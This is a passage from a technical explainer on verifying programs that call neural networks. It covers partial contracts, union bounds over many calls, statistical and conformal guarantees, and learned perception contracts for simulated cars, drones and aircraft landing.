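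Now suppose that, to spare the car's steering motor, an engineer adds a rule that replaces any network output strictly between −0.1 and 0.1 with 0. An error of 0.001, or even less, can now change the steering by 0.1, so the program isn't K-Lipschitz for any K. *A non-local method for robustness analysis of floating point programs* (2012) proposes a weaker condition, which allows small jumps by requiring only that the output change by at most K·d plus a fixed amount. The steering rule satisfies this with K = 1 and a fixed amount of 0.1. With the better sensor, the car has enough slack for the rule, which uses 0.1 and leaves 0.05 for the network's own error.

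The grid program with the nine accelerations has no such slack. At x = 7 with a speed of 2, index 5 avoids the wall and index 6 does not. If the scores for 5 and 6 are almost equal, a tiny error can change the choice. The error margin has to apply to the scores, because a margin on the index, such as "5, give or take 1", would include 6. If each score may be off by η, the best of the first six scores must beat each of the last three by more than 2η.

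Some contracts don't allow even this. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) checks networks used to advise pilots to climb or descend. In one case, the region where it is unsafe to advise a climb and the region where it is unsafe to advise a descent meet at a single point. To avoid a violation, the network would have to switch between the two exactly at that point. Its boundary was slightly off, and no other advice would have been safe there either. More training might shrink the violation, but a network that only approximates the right boundary can't be expected to hit the point exactly. A better solution is to act earlier so that the aircraft never reaches such a situation.

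Jumps can also occur in the code that prepares the network's inputs. In one of the unsafe encounters that Bak and Tran found, the angle to the other aircraft wrapped around from −π to π, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range. The advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision, and Bak and Tran consider the jump a strong candidate for the cause. Giving the network the angle's sine and cosine instead would remove the jump.

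A program that isn't continuous may still be safe. If an obstacle is straight ahead, it may not matter whether a vehicle swerves left or right, so a proof can allow both. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) uses this idea with small networks trained to replace large tables of advice. One set of networks, for climbing and descending, gives the same advice as its table 94.9% of the time. This figure doesn't show whether the other 5.1% can cause a collision, and a network that disagrees with its table may still be safe.

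They therefore divided the possible states of an encounter into small cells and used a network verifier to find all the advice that the network might give in each cell. They then checked whether a collision was possible if the system could give any of this advice anywhere in the cell. This restricted form of havoc adds behaviour that the real network doesn't have, but it removes the need to know exactly where the advice changes. The method proved that a set of networks for turning advice was safe when both aircraft flew at fixed speeds. According to Bak and Tran, that proof covered 74 million cells and took 227 hours of processor time.

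### Contracts proved on part of the inputs

Suppose Marabou, the network verifier, times out on the 1% corner, where both readings are 2.6 or more, but proves the car's contract for all other readings. The sound approach is to havoc the network's output in that corner, which means assuming it could be any value. The contract then has a narrower precondition, and anyone using it must prove that the program never passes the network a pair of readings from the corner.

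The car can get there in four steps, even with the sensor that is accurate to 0.2 and a network that satisfies its contract everywhere else. In this run, the wind again rises by 1 at every step:

| Step | Wind | Position | Sensor error | Reading | Network returns | Bracket | New velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.2 | 1.20 | −2.40 | 0.00 | −2.40 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.60 | −0.2 | 0.40 | +1.64 | 1.24 | −0.76 |
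| 3 | 3 | 2.84 | −0.2 | 2.64 | −3.64 | 1.24 | −4.40 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.44 | +0.2 | 2.64 | unknown | unknown | unknown |

At step 4, both readings are 2.64, and nobody has verified what the network does with that input. If it returns 0, the velocity stays at −4.40, the wind rises to 5, and the car reaches 2.44 − 4.40 + 5 = 3.04, which is off the road. A proof for 99% of the inputs therefore doesn't guarantee that the car stays on the road, even with 99% probability, because the wind and the network's permitted outputs can lead the car to inputs in the remaining 1%.

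A slightly stronger contract on the other 99% solves the problem. Suppose the verifier can prove that the bracket stays between −1.2 and 1.2 there. Each reading after the first is the sum of the last bracket, a wind shift and some sensor errors. When we add two successive readings, the errors partly cancel, and what remains is four errors, each counted once. The sum of the two readings is therefore less than

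2 × 1.2 + 2 × 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 5.2

But two readings in the corner add up to at least 5.2, so the car never reaches the corner. The argument isn't circular, because it uses only earlier calls, which were outside the corner. The car is provably safe even though the network's behaviour in the corner is unknown.

The unverified area can also be much larger without invalidating the proof. With the better sensor and the original limit of 1.25, the car stays within 2.85 of the centre, so its readings stay within 3.05. The border of the square between 3.05 and 3.25 makes up about 12% of its area, and the network's outputs there don't affect the proof. Verifying 88% of the inputs can therefore be enough if they include every reading that can occur, while 99% can be too few if they don't.

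For this reason, a map of where the contract holds is more useful than a percentage. For networks built from ReLU neurons, Teuber and colleagues' tool can list every region where a contract fails. They suggest using this list to retrain the network or to design a conventional controller for those regions. However, *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that computing the exact set of inputs that lead to a given set of outputs is #P-hard. This makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula, which is generally harder than finding one.

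Other tools prove the property on only part of the set. *PREMAP* (2024) builds a collection of non-overlapping regions in which a property provably holds, then adds up their volumes. For a network that lands a simulated lunar module, it took about seven minutes to show that the network selects one particular action on at least 90% of a chosen set of inputs. The 90% is a bound on the failure rate when D is uniform over that set, so it has the same weakness as the 99% in the car example. But *PREMAP* proves the property for every input in the regions, so a program's proof can use them as its narrower precondition.

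Some methods give only a probabilistic guarantee about their map of a network's safe and unsafe inputs. *Enumeration-Guided Training*, for example, searches for a network's unsafe regions and aims to cover 95% of their volume. It uses the results to improve training, which doesn't require finding every violation. For a safety proof, the map would err in the wrong direction, because it would show the missing 5% of the unsafe volume as safe.

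If nobody can prove that a program avoids the unverified inputs, tests can cover those inputs. Vin and colleagues do this for an automatic emergency brake that measures the distance to the car in front using a radar, a laser, and a camera with a learned model. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. The program uses the median of the three measurements. When both guarantees apply, the median is accurate even if the camera's measurement is wrong, because it either is one of the two accurate measurements or lies between them. Vin and colleagues prove this case formally and use simulations only for the other conditions.

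If a fraction q of runs takes place in the proved conditions and tests show that the contract holds in at least a fraction p of the others, it holds overall in at least

q + (1 − q)p

of runs. For example, if q is 80% and p is 99%, the total is 99.8%. With the same computing time, this method gave a stronger guarantee than testing the whole system in all conditions. The result is still a failure rate, and it depends on how often it rains.

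## How do failure probabilities add up over many calls?

A program may call a network millions of times, and a single failure can cause an accident, so verifying the program requires turning a bound on the failure probability of one call into a bound for the whole run. The simplest tool for this is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

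### Adding up failures in a proof

Barthe and colleagues built their program logic, aHL, around this one inequality. Write {P} C {Q} : β for a triple with failure probability β. P and Q are ordinary conditions on the program's variables and don't mention probability, so β carries all the probabilistic information. These are the main rules:

- **Sequence.** If {P} C₁ {R} : β₁ and {R} C₂ {Q} : β₂, then {P} C₁; C₂ {Q} : β₁ + β₂.
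- **Conjunction.** If {P} C {Q₁} : β₁ and {P} C {Q₂} : β₂, then {P} C {Q₁ and Q₂} : β₁ + β₂.
- **If-statement.** If both branches have failure probability β, so does the whole statement, because only one branch runs.
- **Bounded loop.** If each pass preserves the loop's invariant with failure probability β, and there are at most k passes, then the invariant holds at the end with failure probability kβ.

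The sequence rule works because a triple's bound holds for every starting state that satisfies its precondition. C₁ ends outside R with probability at most β₁. If C₁ ends inside R, then C₂ violates Q with probability at most β₂, whichever state in R it starts from.

The car's controller is deterministic, so its failure probability β can be strictly between 0 and 1 only if something else adds randomness. Suppose a memory error in the car's computer corrupts the network's output with probability at most β in each call, whatever the readings are, and the network satisfies its exact contract when no error occurs. Each step then preserves the invariant from the car's proof with probability at least 1 − β, so the car stays on the road for k steps with probability at least 1 − kβ.

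An ordinary proof tool can add up these failure probabilities. Barthe and colleagues add a variable to the program that starts at 0 and grows by β at each random step, and they treat every step as if it had succeeded. Standard Hoare logic can then prove that the car is on the road and that the variable is at most kβ. This gives the same result.

The logic also allows an adversary outside the program to pick each input after seeing the earlier outputs. This doesn't weaken the bound, because β already holds for the worst input.

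One example is a program that picks the best of m options after adding noise to every score to protect people's privacy. Let s be the privacy setting, where a smaller s means more noise. The noise on one score exceeds (2/s) · ln(m/β) with probability at most β/m. Over m passes through the loop, these failure probabilities add up to at most β. If no failure occurs, the chosen option's score is within (4/s) · ln(m/β) of the best. With s = 1 and β = 1%, this margin is 27.6 for 10 options and 46.1 for 1,000, so a hundred times as many random steps widen it by only two thirds. The designers can calculate this margin because they have an exact formula for how quickly large amounts of noise become rare, but nobody has such a formula for the errors of a trained network.

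Smith, Hsu and Albarghouthi automated proofs of this kind in *Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability* (2018). Their tool takes one path through the program, adds up the failure probabilities along it, and extends the proof to similar paths. Suppose a program flips a fair coin, then violates its postcondition with probability p after heads and p/2 after tails. The true failure probability is 0.75p. Adding the figures for the two paths would give 1.5p, but because only one path can happen, the tool can take the larger figure, p. They tested the tool mainly on privacy algorithms, and on a program for hardware that sometimes makes errors, like the car's computer above.

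### When it matters whether failures are independent

The union bound holds whether or not the failures are independent, but it doesn't get tighter when they are. Smith and colleagues accept this limitation in return for automation.

Suppose a program makes 100 calls, each of which fails with probability 1%, and can tolerate up to five failures. The expected number of failures is 1. If the failures are independent, the probability of six or more is about 0.05%. If the failures could be dependent in any way, that probability could be as high as 1 in 6, because failures might always come in batches of six.

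Assuming independence without evidence is most dangerous when one component is supposed to back up another. Take two detectors that each miss 1% of pedestrians. The union bound shows that at least one of them fails at most 2% of the time. People often multiply the two figures and conclude that both fail only 0.01% of the time. The correct formula is the chain rule:

Pr(both fail) = Pr(first fails) × Pr(second fails, given that the first has failed)

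If both detectors miss the same pedestrians in fog, the second always fails when the first does. They then fail together 1% of the time, a hundred times the rate we get by multiplying their separate failure rates. Testing each detector separately can't reveal this. We have to test the second one on the first one's failures, and 10,000 pedestrians provide only about 100 of those.

When a program needs every component to work and failures tend to occur together, adding the components' failure probabilities overestimates the program's chance of failing, because several failures may spoil the same run. If one component is a backup for another, multiplying their failure probabilities underestimates the chance that both fail.

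Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, apply both rules to a care-home robot that a language model controls. One layer of checks compares the robot's plan with its instructions and the home's policies. The next decides whether the robot may operate in its current surroundings, and the last prevents collisions as it moves. They argue that these checks need separate layers because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Their illustrative probabilities that the layers work are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, and the union bound gives

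0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77

as a lower bound on the probability that all three work. Assuming independence would give 0.787. If the first layer filters out plans that would have caused trouble later, the later layers do better on the plans that remain. With assumed conditional probabilities of 0.94 and 0.96, the chain rule gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857.

These calculations are easy to get wrong. Bensalem and colleagues give another bound, which adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together. If that probability is 2% for each pair, the bound is 0.83. They present it as a lower bound, but it is an upper bound, because it leaves out the correction for runs in which all three layers fail. Their exact calculation includes that correction and gives 0.826. The chain rule, which gives 0.857, is also exact, so the two results can't both be right for the same robot. For the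 conditional probability of 0.94 to be correct, the first two layers would have to fail together in 4.3% of runs instead of 2%. In a real system, engineers would need to measure all these quantities on the same runs.

### Thirty-six million calls

Suppose the car's program calls its network ten times a second, and the probability of any failure in 1,000 hours must be at most 0.001. There are 10 × 3,600 × 1,000 = 36 million calls, so by the union bound it is enough if

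β ≤ 0.001 / 36,000,000 ≈ 0.000000000028

or 2.8 in 100 billion. Independence would hardly relax this requirement. With independent failures, the same β gives a total of 0.0009995 instead of 0.001.

Confirming such a small failure probability by testing takes an enormous number of tests. If n independent tests produce no failures, the failure probability is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence. The car would need about 108 billion tests without a failure, or about 171 billion if one test failed.

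At ten calls a second, 108 billion calls take about 340 years of driving. A computer that evaluates a million pairs of readings per second would need only 30 hours, so for a small network the main obstacle is finding 108 billion independent inputs with the same distribution as those the program will pass to the network.

We can instead test complete runs. To show with 95% confidence that a run fails with probability at most 0.001, we need about 3,000 failure-free runs of 1,000 driving hours each. This also takes 108 billion calls, but it requires weaker assumptions because only the runs have to be independent, not the calls within them.

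Unlike β, the allowance δ for an unlucky test sample counts only once over the 36 million calls. All the calls rely on the same estimate of the network's failure rate, which is either correct for all of them or wrong for all of them. If the proof relies on several separate estimates, their δs add up.

The exact contract has β = 0, so the bound stays at 0 over any number of calls, which is why the original theorem about the car covers unlimited time. With any fixed β above 0, the bound reaches 100% after 1/β calls and then gives no information. For β = 2.8 in 100 billion, this takes about 114 years of driving. A tighter bound than the union bound wouldn't restore the unlimited guarantee if each call really fails with probability β, independently of the past, because a failure will then happen eventually with probability 1. A guarantee for unlimited time would require β to shrink from call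 to call, for example by half each time, so that the sum stays small, but a fixed network doesn't become more reliable as the car drives.

### Bounds from labelled examples

Statistical sketching, which Bastani proposed in 2021, fills in a missing part of a program so that a statistical guarantee holds. The program uses a trained network's answer if the network's confidence score is above a threshold and otherwise returns "unknown". The programmer leaves the threshold blank, and a tool called StatCoder fills it in from labelled examples. A safe threshold always exists, because a program that always returns "unknown" is never wrong. The aim is to answer as often as possible while keeping the failure rate at or below ε with confidence 1 − δ.

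StatCoder first calculates how many mistakes the threshold may make on the n examples. This is the largest number k such that a component with a true failure rate of ε would make k or fewer mistakes with probability at most δ. With ε = δ = 5%, 100 examples allow one mistake and 59 examples allow none. With fewer than 59, even a perfect score is too little evidence, so the program always returns "unknown".

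If the program processes a list of up to N images, the simplest approach is to allow each call to fail with probability at most ε/N. By the union bound, the probability that any call on the list fails is then at most ε. This holds even if the images are related, as long as each one has the same distribution as the examples. If the maximum length is unknown, StatCoder can estimate a length that lists rarely exceed and reserve half of ε for the lists that exceed it. When a program contains several learned steps, StatCoder also searches for the best way to divide ε between them.

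Bastani tested 20 combinations of tasks and program components on lists of up to three handwritten digits, with ε = δ = 5%.

| Method | Average rate of "unknown" | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| StatCoder | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Equal division of the budget | 13.4% | 0.6% |
| No mistakes allowed on the examples | 41.5% | 0.0% |

All three methods had failure rates well below the permitted 5%, so the bounds are cautious. Real photographs were harder, and even with ε = δ = 20%, the programs returned "unknown" for 29% of them on average. A program that looked for people near a car returned "unknown" for 90%.

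Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of "unknown". It uses labelled examples to set a score threshold that the correct answer usually meets, then includes every answer that meets it. For new inputs from the same source, the set contains the correct answer with a chosen probability, such as 99%.

Barnaby, Chen and colleagues (2025) use such sets throughout a program in *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*. In their example, a network reads four handwritten digits and returns the sets {3}, {0, 8}, {6, 9} and {7}. A program that counts the digits greater than 5 then returns {2, 3}, because the second digit could be 0 or 8. If each set misses the correct digit with probability at most 1%, then by the union bound the probability that any of the four misses is at most 4%, so {2, 3} contains the correct count with probability at least 96%. This resembles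 the joint analysis of code and network, except that the sets come from data and may be wrong.

Trying every combination soon takes a lot of computation. Five images with four possible labels each make 1,024 combinations. Barnaby and colleagues reduce the work with interval analysis, which works forwards from the digits and backwards from the desired result. They use the sets to learn programs from a user's examples, so that one misread digit doesn't make their tool discard the right program. The tool found the intended program in 98% of 112 tasks, compared with at most 65% for earlier methods. The experiment shows the sets are useful, but it didn't test safety over millions of calls.

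### When the program influences its own inputs

In Bastani's digit programs, the images exist before the program starts. But the car's steering affects the network's later readings, so test readings from another controller may not include any of the dangerous ones.

Suppose engineers collect readings while a conventional controller drives the car with the ideal formula, which keeps the bracket at 0. The wind shift and the sensor errors can then move the car at most 1.75 from the centre, so no reading exceeds 2. A new network that satisfies its contract everywhere except in the corner where both readings are 2.6 or more will pass every test on these readings, even if there are 108 billion of them. But when the network drives the car, the car can reach that corner within four steps and then leave the road, as in the earlier example.

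A change in the inputs does less harm when the program only selects from inputs that the tests covered. Suppose a second detector fails on 1% of all photographs, and the program calls it only for the 2% that the first detector found doubtful. The second detector may then fail in half of its calls, but it still fails on at most 1% of all photographs, so a bound on the failure rate per photograph remains correct. The car's program, in contrast, creates readings that were never in the test data.

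aHL avoids the problem because its β holds for every input. We can't put a measured failure rate ε in its place in the loop rule unless we also show that the program's inputs follow the test distribution at every step.

### Testing complete runs

The most direct solution is to run the tests with the network in control. Vin and colleagues do this with ScenicProver, which counts each simulated run as one test.

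Their tool builds on probabilistic contracts, whose theory Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay developed in a 2011 paper. Such a contract comes with a probability that the component satisfies it. In ScenicProver, this probability can come from tests, a proof in the theorem prover Lean, or an assumption that the user states openly. ScenicProver then combines the results with three main rules:

- If one contract implies a weaker one, the weaker contract keeps the same probability and confidence.
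- If two contracts hold in at least p₁ and p₂ of runs, both hold together in at least p₁ + p₂ − 1 of runs. The two confidences multiply, on the assumption that the evidence for each is independent.
- If one contract covers a fraction q of runs and another covers the rest, at least one of their guarantees holds in at least q·p₁ + (1 − q)·p₂ of runs. Vin and colleagues call this new rule weak merge.

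Composing several components into a system uses the second rule, which is the union bound again. Weak merge gives a higher probability but a weaker contract, since only one of the two guarantees has to hold. The guarantee is no weaker if both contracts guarantee the same thing, as they do for the automatic emergency brake, where both guarantee an accurate distance.

In the second study, a drone flies along a wall in wind. It must keep at least a metre from the wall and the ground, and move closer whenever it is too far away. The proof covers flights with good satellite reception and limited wind, and assumes that the sensors and motors meet their specifications under those conditions. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the Lean proofs for the brake by hand, while Claude Code wrote the ones for the drone in a few minutes.

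The table shows lower bounds on the percentage of safe runs after eight hours of testing.

| System | Share of conditions covered by the proof | Bound from the testing baseline | Bound from proof and tests | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake | 35% | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone | 53% | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

For the drone, the baseline completed 1,752 simulated flights without a failure, and the combined method completed 1,738. The combined method also drew 1,980 flights whose starting conditions met the proof's assumptions, and counted them as passed without simulating them. Its bound is therefore based on 3,718 flights instead of 1,752, which roughly halves the permitted failure rate, to up to 0.19% per flight. This improvement is useful but modest, since the bound still allows almost two failures in 1,000 flights.

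The figures for the brake need more caution. The detailed results show that the baseline tested only the perception system, which estimates the distance to the car in front, although Vin and colleagues describe it as a test of the whole system. Both methods assume that the brakes work as specified in at least 99% of runs. The baseline's 91.55% is the tested 92.55% for perception minus 1% for possible brake failures.

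The results for perception also seem to contradict each other. By combining proof and tests, Vin and colleagues conclude that perception is accurate in at least 95.59% of runs, with 99.9% confidence. Yet in the baseline's direct tests on the same simulated scenario, it was accurate in only 3,374 of 3,594 valid runs, or 93.88%. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps the simulated radar or laser sometimes breaks the guarantee that the proof assumes, which would make the 95.59% bound wrong. Comparing the combined bound with direct tests takes little effort and can catch such problems.

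A bound from simulated runs may not hold on the road if real wind behaves differently from simulated wind. Vin and colleagues also leave guarantees for unlimited time to future work.

One claimed advantage of contracts is that engineers need to test only the components they have changed. This is true when the other contracts hold for every input. But a probability estimated by testing applies to the kinds of runs that were tested, and a new controller produces different runs. If the new controller makes a car brake later, the car's camera will see other cars from closer up, and the probability estimated for the camera may no longer apply even though the camera is unchanged.

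### Limiting the effect of the shift

Another solution is to draw the test data from one distribution and prove that the program's inputs can't differ from it too much. If no set of inputs is more than r times as likely in use as in the tests, a failure rate of ε in the tests means a failure rate of at most rε in use.

For the car, we can calculate r if the sensor errors are random in a known way. Suppose each error is uniform between −0.25 and 0.25 and independent of everything that happened before. Wherever the car is, its next reading is then spread evenly over an interval of length 0.5. The permitted readings cover an interval of length 6.5, which is 13 times as long. The network receives two readings, so no set of permitted pairs can be more than 13 × 13 = 169 times as likely as it would be if we drew pairs uniformly from the whole square. This holds however the network has steered and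 whatever the wind has done. (The first call needs a separate check, because the previous reading is then exactly 0.)

We could therefore test the network on pairs drawn uniformly from the square and multiply the failure rate by 169. This removes the problem with the conventional controller's data, because uniform tests also cover the corner. Meeting the target for 1,000 hours would take about 18 trillion tests without a failure, or about seven months at a million tests per second.

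The method becomes impractical with more inputs. If each input contributed a factor of 13, the Racetrack network's 14 inputs would give a factor of about 4 quadrillion. The method also needs the actual distribution of the sensor errors, whereas the car's original model only limits their size. If the sensor is always off by exactly 0.25 in rain, the car may receive the same few readings repeatedly, and there is no finite r.

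A common alternative measures the shift by total variation distance, the largest possible difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. If this distance is d, the failure rate in use is at most ε + d. This bound is useful for a few calls but not for millions, because even with d = 0.001, the union bound reaches 100% within 1,000 calls, or less than two minutes of driving.

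These difficulties are greater for language models that act as agents. Each step depends on the text of all the earlier ones, so engineers can't count the steps of one run as independent tests. Bensalem and colleagues list several statistical methods that could help. Some tolerate dependence within a run, others weaken a conformal guarantee according to the total variation distance, and others remain valid if engineers keep collecting data and checking the result. None yet handles changing behaviour, several different layers of checks and related failures at once. The uncertainty in the estimates also grows with each layer. If several layers use the same language model, one weakness can disable them all. If the provider updates that model, engineers have to estimate every probability again.

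Another open problem is what to do when conditions drift from those in the tests. An ordinary contract gives no guarantee once its precondition fails. Bensalem and colleagues propose contracts that weaken gradually, so that a small violation of the precondition causes only a proportionally small loss in the guarantee. This is straightforward for the car because we can measure how far a reading lies outside the permitted range. For a language model, we would first have to define a measure of how much two plans differ in meaning. Counting changed words would not be enough, since changing one word can reverse an instruction and a complete rewording may leave its meaning the same.

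They also leave multi-agent systems for future work. In their robot, the first layer checks that a plan follows from an authorised person's instructions, but it doesn't check messages from other agents. Such messages can mislead an agent even if each is harmless by itself. An extended system would have to trace every instruction back to an authorised person, and its bounds would have to allow for agents that share infrastructure and fail together.

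## Where does a contract come from when the input is an image?

The proof about the car assumes a sensor that is never off by more than 0.25 metres. Suppose the car has a camera instead, and a neural network estimates the car's position from each picture. The obvious contract seems to be that if a picture shows the road from position p, the network's estimate must be within 0.25 metres of p.

A network verifier can't use this contract. It needs a precondition on the network's inputs, which are now pixels, and nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels show the road from two metres inside its edge, since the road could be wet, freshly painted or half hidden behind a lorry. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reports that without a precondition, verifiers always return counterexamples that no camera would record on a road,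 such as images without any texture.

### From the true position to the permitted readings

One way around the problem is to leave the pixels out. A perception contract is a map M from the true state of the world to the set of readings that the network may return in that state. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of it:

- **Conformance.** In every state x that the system can reach, and in every environment from a stated set, the reading lies in M(x).
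- **Correctness.** The system stays safe even if the reading in each state x can be any member of M(x).

The environment here means everything else that affects the picture, such as fog or the angle of the sun.

The usual methods for conventional code can prove correctness, because the proof lets the network's answer be any value in M(x) and doesn't involve pixels or the network itself. For the car, M(p) is the interval from p − 0.25 to p + 0.25, which the original proof already covers. If the steering follows the ideal formula y − 2x exactly, the proof tolerates errors of up to about 0.67. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with a bad speedometer. If it's never off by more than 5 miles per hour, you can avoid speeding by staying 5 below the limit.

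Conformance is a claim about the road, the weather, the camera and the network together. Proving it would require a mathematical model of how a camera turns a road into pixels, so the evidence for it comes from samples, which are pictures taken from known positions. If both conditions hold, the system is safe, by the same kind of induction over time as before. Conformance refers to the states that the system can reach, but Li and colleagues point out that a very crude overestimate of those states is enough, which avoids circularity.

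### Learning a contract for lane keeping

The permitted error doesn't have to be the same everywhere. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023), Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues start from control software that is provably safe when its readings are perfect, and take the inductive invariant from the safety proof. They accept an estimate, however wrong, if acting on it preserves the invariant.

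Their main example is a simulated electric car in a lane four metres wide. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings, other code estimates the car's distance d from the centre line and its heading angle ψ, and a standard controller steers. The invariant is that √(d² + ψ²) never grows from one step to the next. A car that starts within 1.2 metres and 15 degrees of the centre line therefore stays within about 1.23 metres of it, which is less than the 2 metres to the edge of the lane.

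This invariant was too strict. When the car is slightly to the right of the centre line, a small error can make it seem to be on the left, so the controller steers further right and the distance grows. Astorga and colleagues therefore allowed the quantity to grow as long as it stays below 1, which doesn't affect the 1.23 metres.

Two programs run alternately to find the contract. The first learns a decision tree that separates acceptable pairs of true and estimated values from unacceptable ones. The second, the optimisation solver Gurobi, searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant. Any such pair becomes a new training example, and the process repeats until Gurobi finds none.

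The training data were 24,144 simulated images, divided into 40 regions by the car's position and heading. In 30 regions, every image led to an acceptable estimate, and the tool found a contract for each, even when the car's speed could vary between 2.5 and 3 metres per second. The other ten contained images on which the controller broke the invariant, for example when the car was near the edge of the lane and facing outwards. The contracts there covered only the acceptable estimates.

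One contract applies when the car is between 0.6 and 1.2 metres left of the centre line and pointing slightly back towards it. If the distance error in metres plus the heading error in radians is below 0.163, the heading error must be below 0.132 radians, or about 7.6 degrees. If the sum is larger, two other conditions apply. Positive errors make the controller steer left, away from the centre, and the rule for smaller sums sets no limit on negative errors. Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts by hand, and this example supports their view.

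An older method, from *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* by Hsieh, Li and colleagues, describes the acceptable errors with simple shapes such as balls. When Astorga and colleagues compared the two methods, the older one took about 5 seconds per region and the newer one about 95. But in regions where some estimates were unacceptable, the older method's shapes left out almost half of the acceptable estimates on average.

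Astorga and colleagues then tested the decision trees on 800 simulated drives, each with at least 400 readings. The trees agreed with a direct check of the invariant on 99.9% of readings in the safe regions and on 80% to 89% in the others. These figures measure how well a tree separates acceptable estimates from unacceptable ones, not the share of readings that satisfy the contract.

The team has not proved the whole car safe, because the network violates its contract in the ten bad regions. Somebody would still have to show that the car never enters them, as with the unverified corner of readings in the cross-wind example. The correctness proof also has a small gap, because Gurobi approximates the trigonometric functions and sometimes returned counterexamples that the tree had already excluded. When it returned only those, the team accepted the contract, which they admit is technically not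 a proof.

### Landing an aircraft

The lane-keeping study fixed its set of environments in advance. Li and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds a suitable set. They tried it on a simulated aircraft that approaches a runway from 2.3 kilometres away and must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes. A network finds key points of the runway in the camera image, and geometry then gives the aircraft's position and orientation. The environments differ in the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. The algorithm works as follows:

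1. Sample states and environments, run the perception code on them and fit M to the results. M(x) is a ball centred on the typical reading in state x, with a radius large enough to contain a chosen share of the readings.
2. Compute all the states that the aircraft could reach if each reading could be anything in M(x).
3. If these states stay inside the boxes, stop and report success. If at some moment they all lie outside, report a counterexample. Otherwise, split the starting states into smaller sets, remove environments with bad readings and return to step 1.

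After 12 rounds of refinement, the algorithm had a contract that it could prove correct, and 92.4% of about 40,000 samples conformed to it. Li and colleagues then simulated 30 landings in the environments that the algorithm had kept, and the aircraft stayed inside the boxes every time. In the environments that the algorithm had removed, the aircraft left the boxes in eight out of ten landings.

The removed environments included most of the dim ones, as expected, but also a patch with nearly normal ambient light, because glare from the sun hid the runway. With the sun at the same angle and much less ambient light, the sunlight helped and the aircraft could land. For a wider range of starting positions, the algorithm reported a counterexample, and all 30 simulations of it left the boxes.

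The safety theorem requires every reading to lie in M(x). In the 30 good landings, 410 of about 30,000 readings fell outside it, an average of about 14 per landing. One landing also left the set of states that the algorithm had computed as reachable, although it stayed inside the boxes. So the theorem can't fully explain why these landings were safe. Perhaps an aircraft responds slowly enough that an occasional bad reading does little harm.

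Li and colleagues aimed for 90% conformance with 99.9% confidence, and chose the number of samples using Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. The inequality assumes that M is fixed before sampling, but here the samples determine M. Checking the finished contract on fresh, independent samples would solve this problem.

A second case study, a drone flying through a series of gates, was harder. Li and colleagues settled for a 70% conformance target, and the algorithm took 23 rounds to reach a provably correct contract. All 20 simulated flights in the remaining environments succeeded, while 19 of 20 in the excluded ones failed. The remaining set evidently predicts well where the drone can fly, even though more than a quarter of the samples violated the contract.

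Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) generalise the correctness condition in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*. The system must converge to its desired path, not only stay inside an invariant, whichever readings in M(x) it receives. They use this requirement to find the conditions in which the landing system remains stable.

### Using the contract to correct readings

A moving car doesn't know its true position, so it can't check its readings against M, but it can use M in reverse. For any reading y, let M⁻¹(y) be the set of states in which M allows y. If the cross-wind car's reading is 2, its true position is between 1.75 and 2.25. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) learned such reverse maps from data.

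Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use them to replace risky readings. Their program computes M⁻¹(y), picks the riskiest state in it and acts as if the car were in that state. They prove that this preserves the invariant under two main assumptions. The network must conform to M, and any action that is safe in one state must also be safe in every less risky state.

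The second assumption makes sense for the distance to the car in front. If braking is safe when that car is 10 metres away, it is also safe at 15 metres. But it can't hold for lane keeping. Steering hard left may save a car at the right edge of its lane, but it would take a car at the left edge off the road, so neither state can count as the less risky one. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the system that Miao and colleagues tested, which both steers and keeps its distance.

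The test results are still encouraging. The team simulated 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. The car was safe in all of them with perfect readings. It was safe only in the nine with clear skies when the readings came from LaneNet and the object detector YOLO, and it crashed or left its lane in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and kept the other nine safe, and the corrected drives took only 2.8% longer on average than drives with perfect readings.

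In the remaining 12 combinations, some true states in the logs fell outside the set that the program had computed. The team had learned this set from about 5,000 pairs of true states and readings. In a separate test, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

### Deriving the contract from the rest of the system

The contracts described so far are fitted to the errors of one particular network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) instead computes a contract from the controller and a model of the vehicle, without examining the network. This contract is the weakest assumption, a condition that perception satisfies if and only if the whole system is safe. If perception violates it, the modelled system can fail, which a violation of an ordinary contract doesn't guarantee.

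The weakest assumption is a condition on whole sequences of readings, which lets it accept errors that a limit on each reading would reject. Suppose the cross-wind car steers by the ideal formula, and its camera is crooked, so every reading is 0.9 too high. This is well above the limit of 0.67. But with the ideal formula,

next position = shift − 2(current error) + (previous error)

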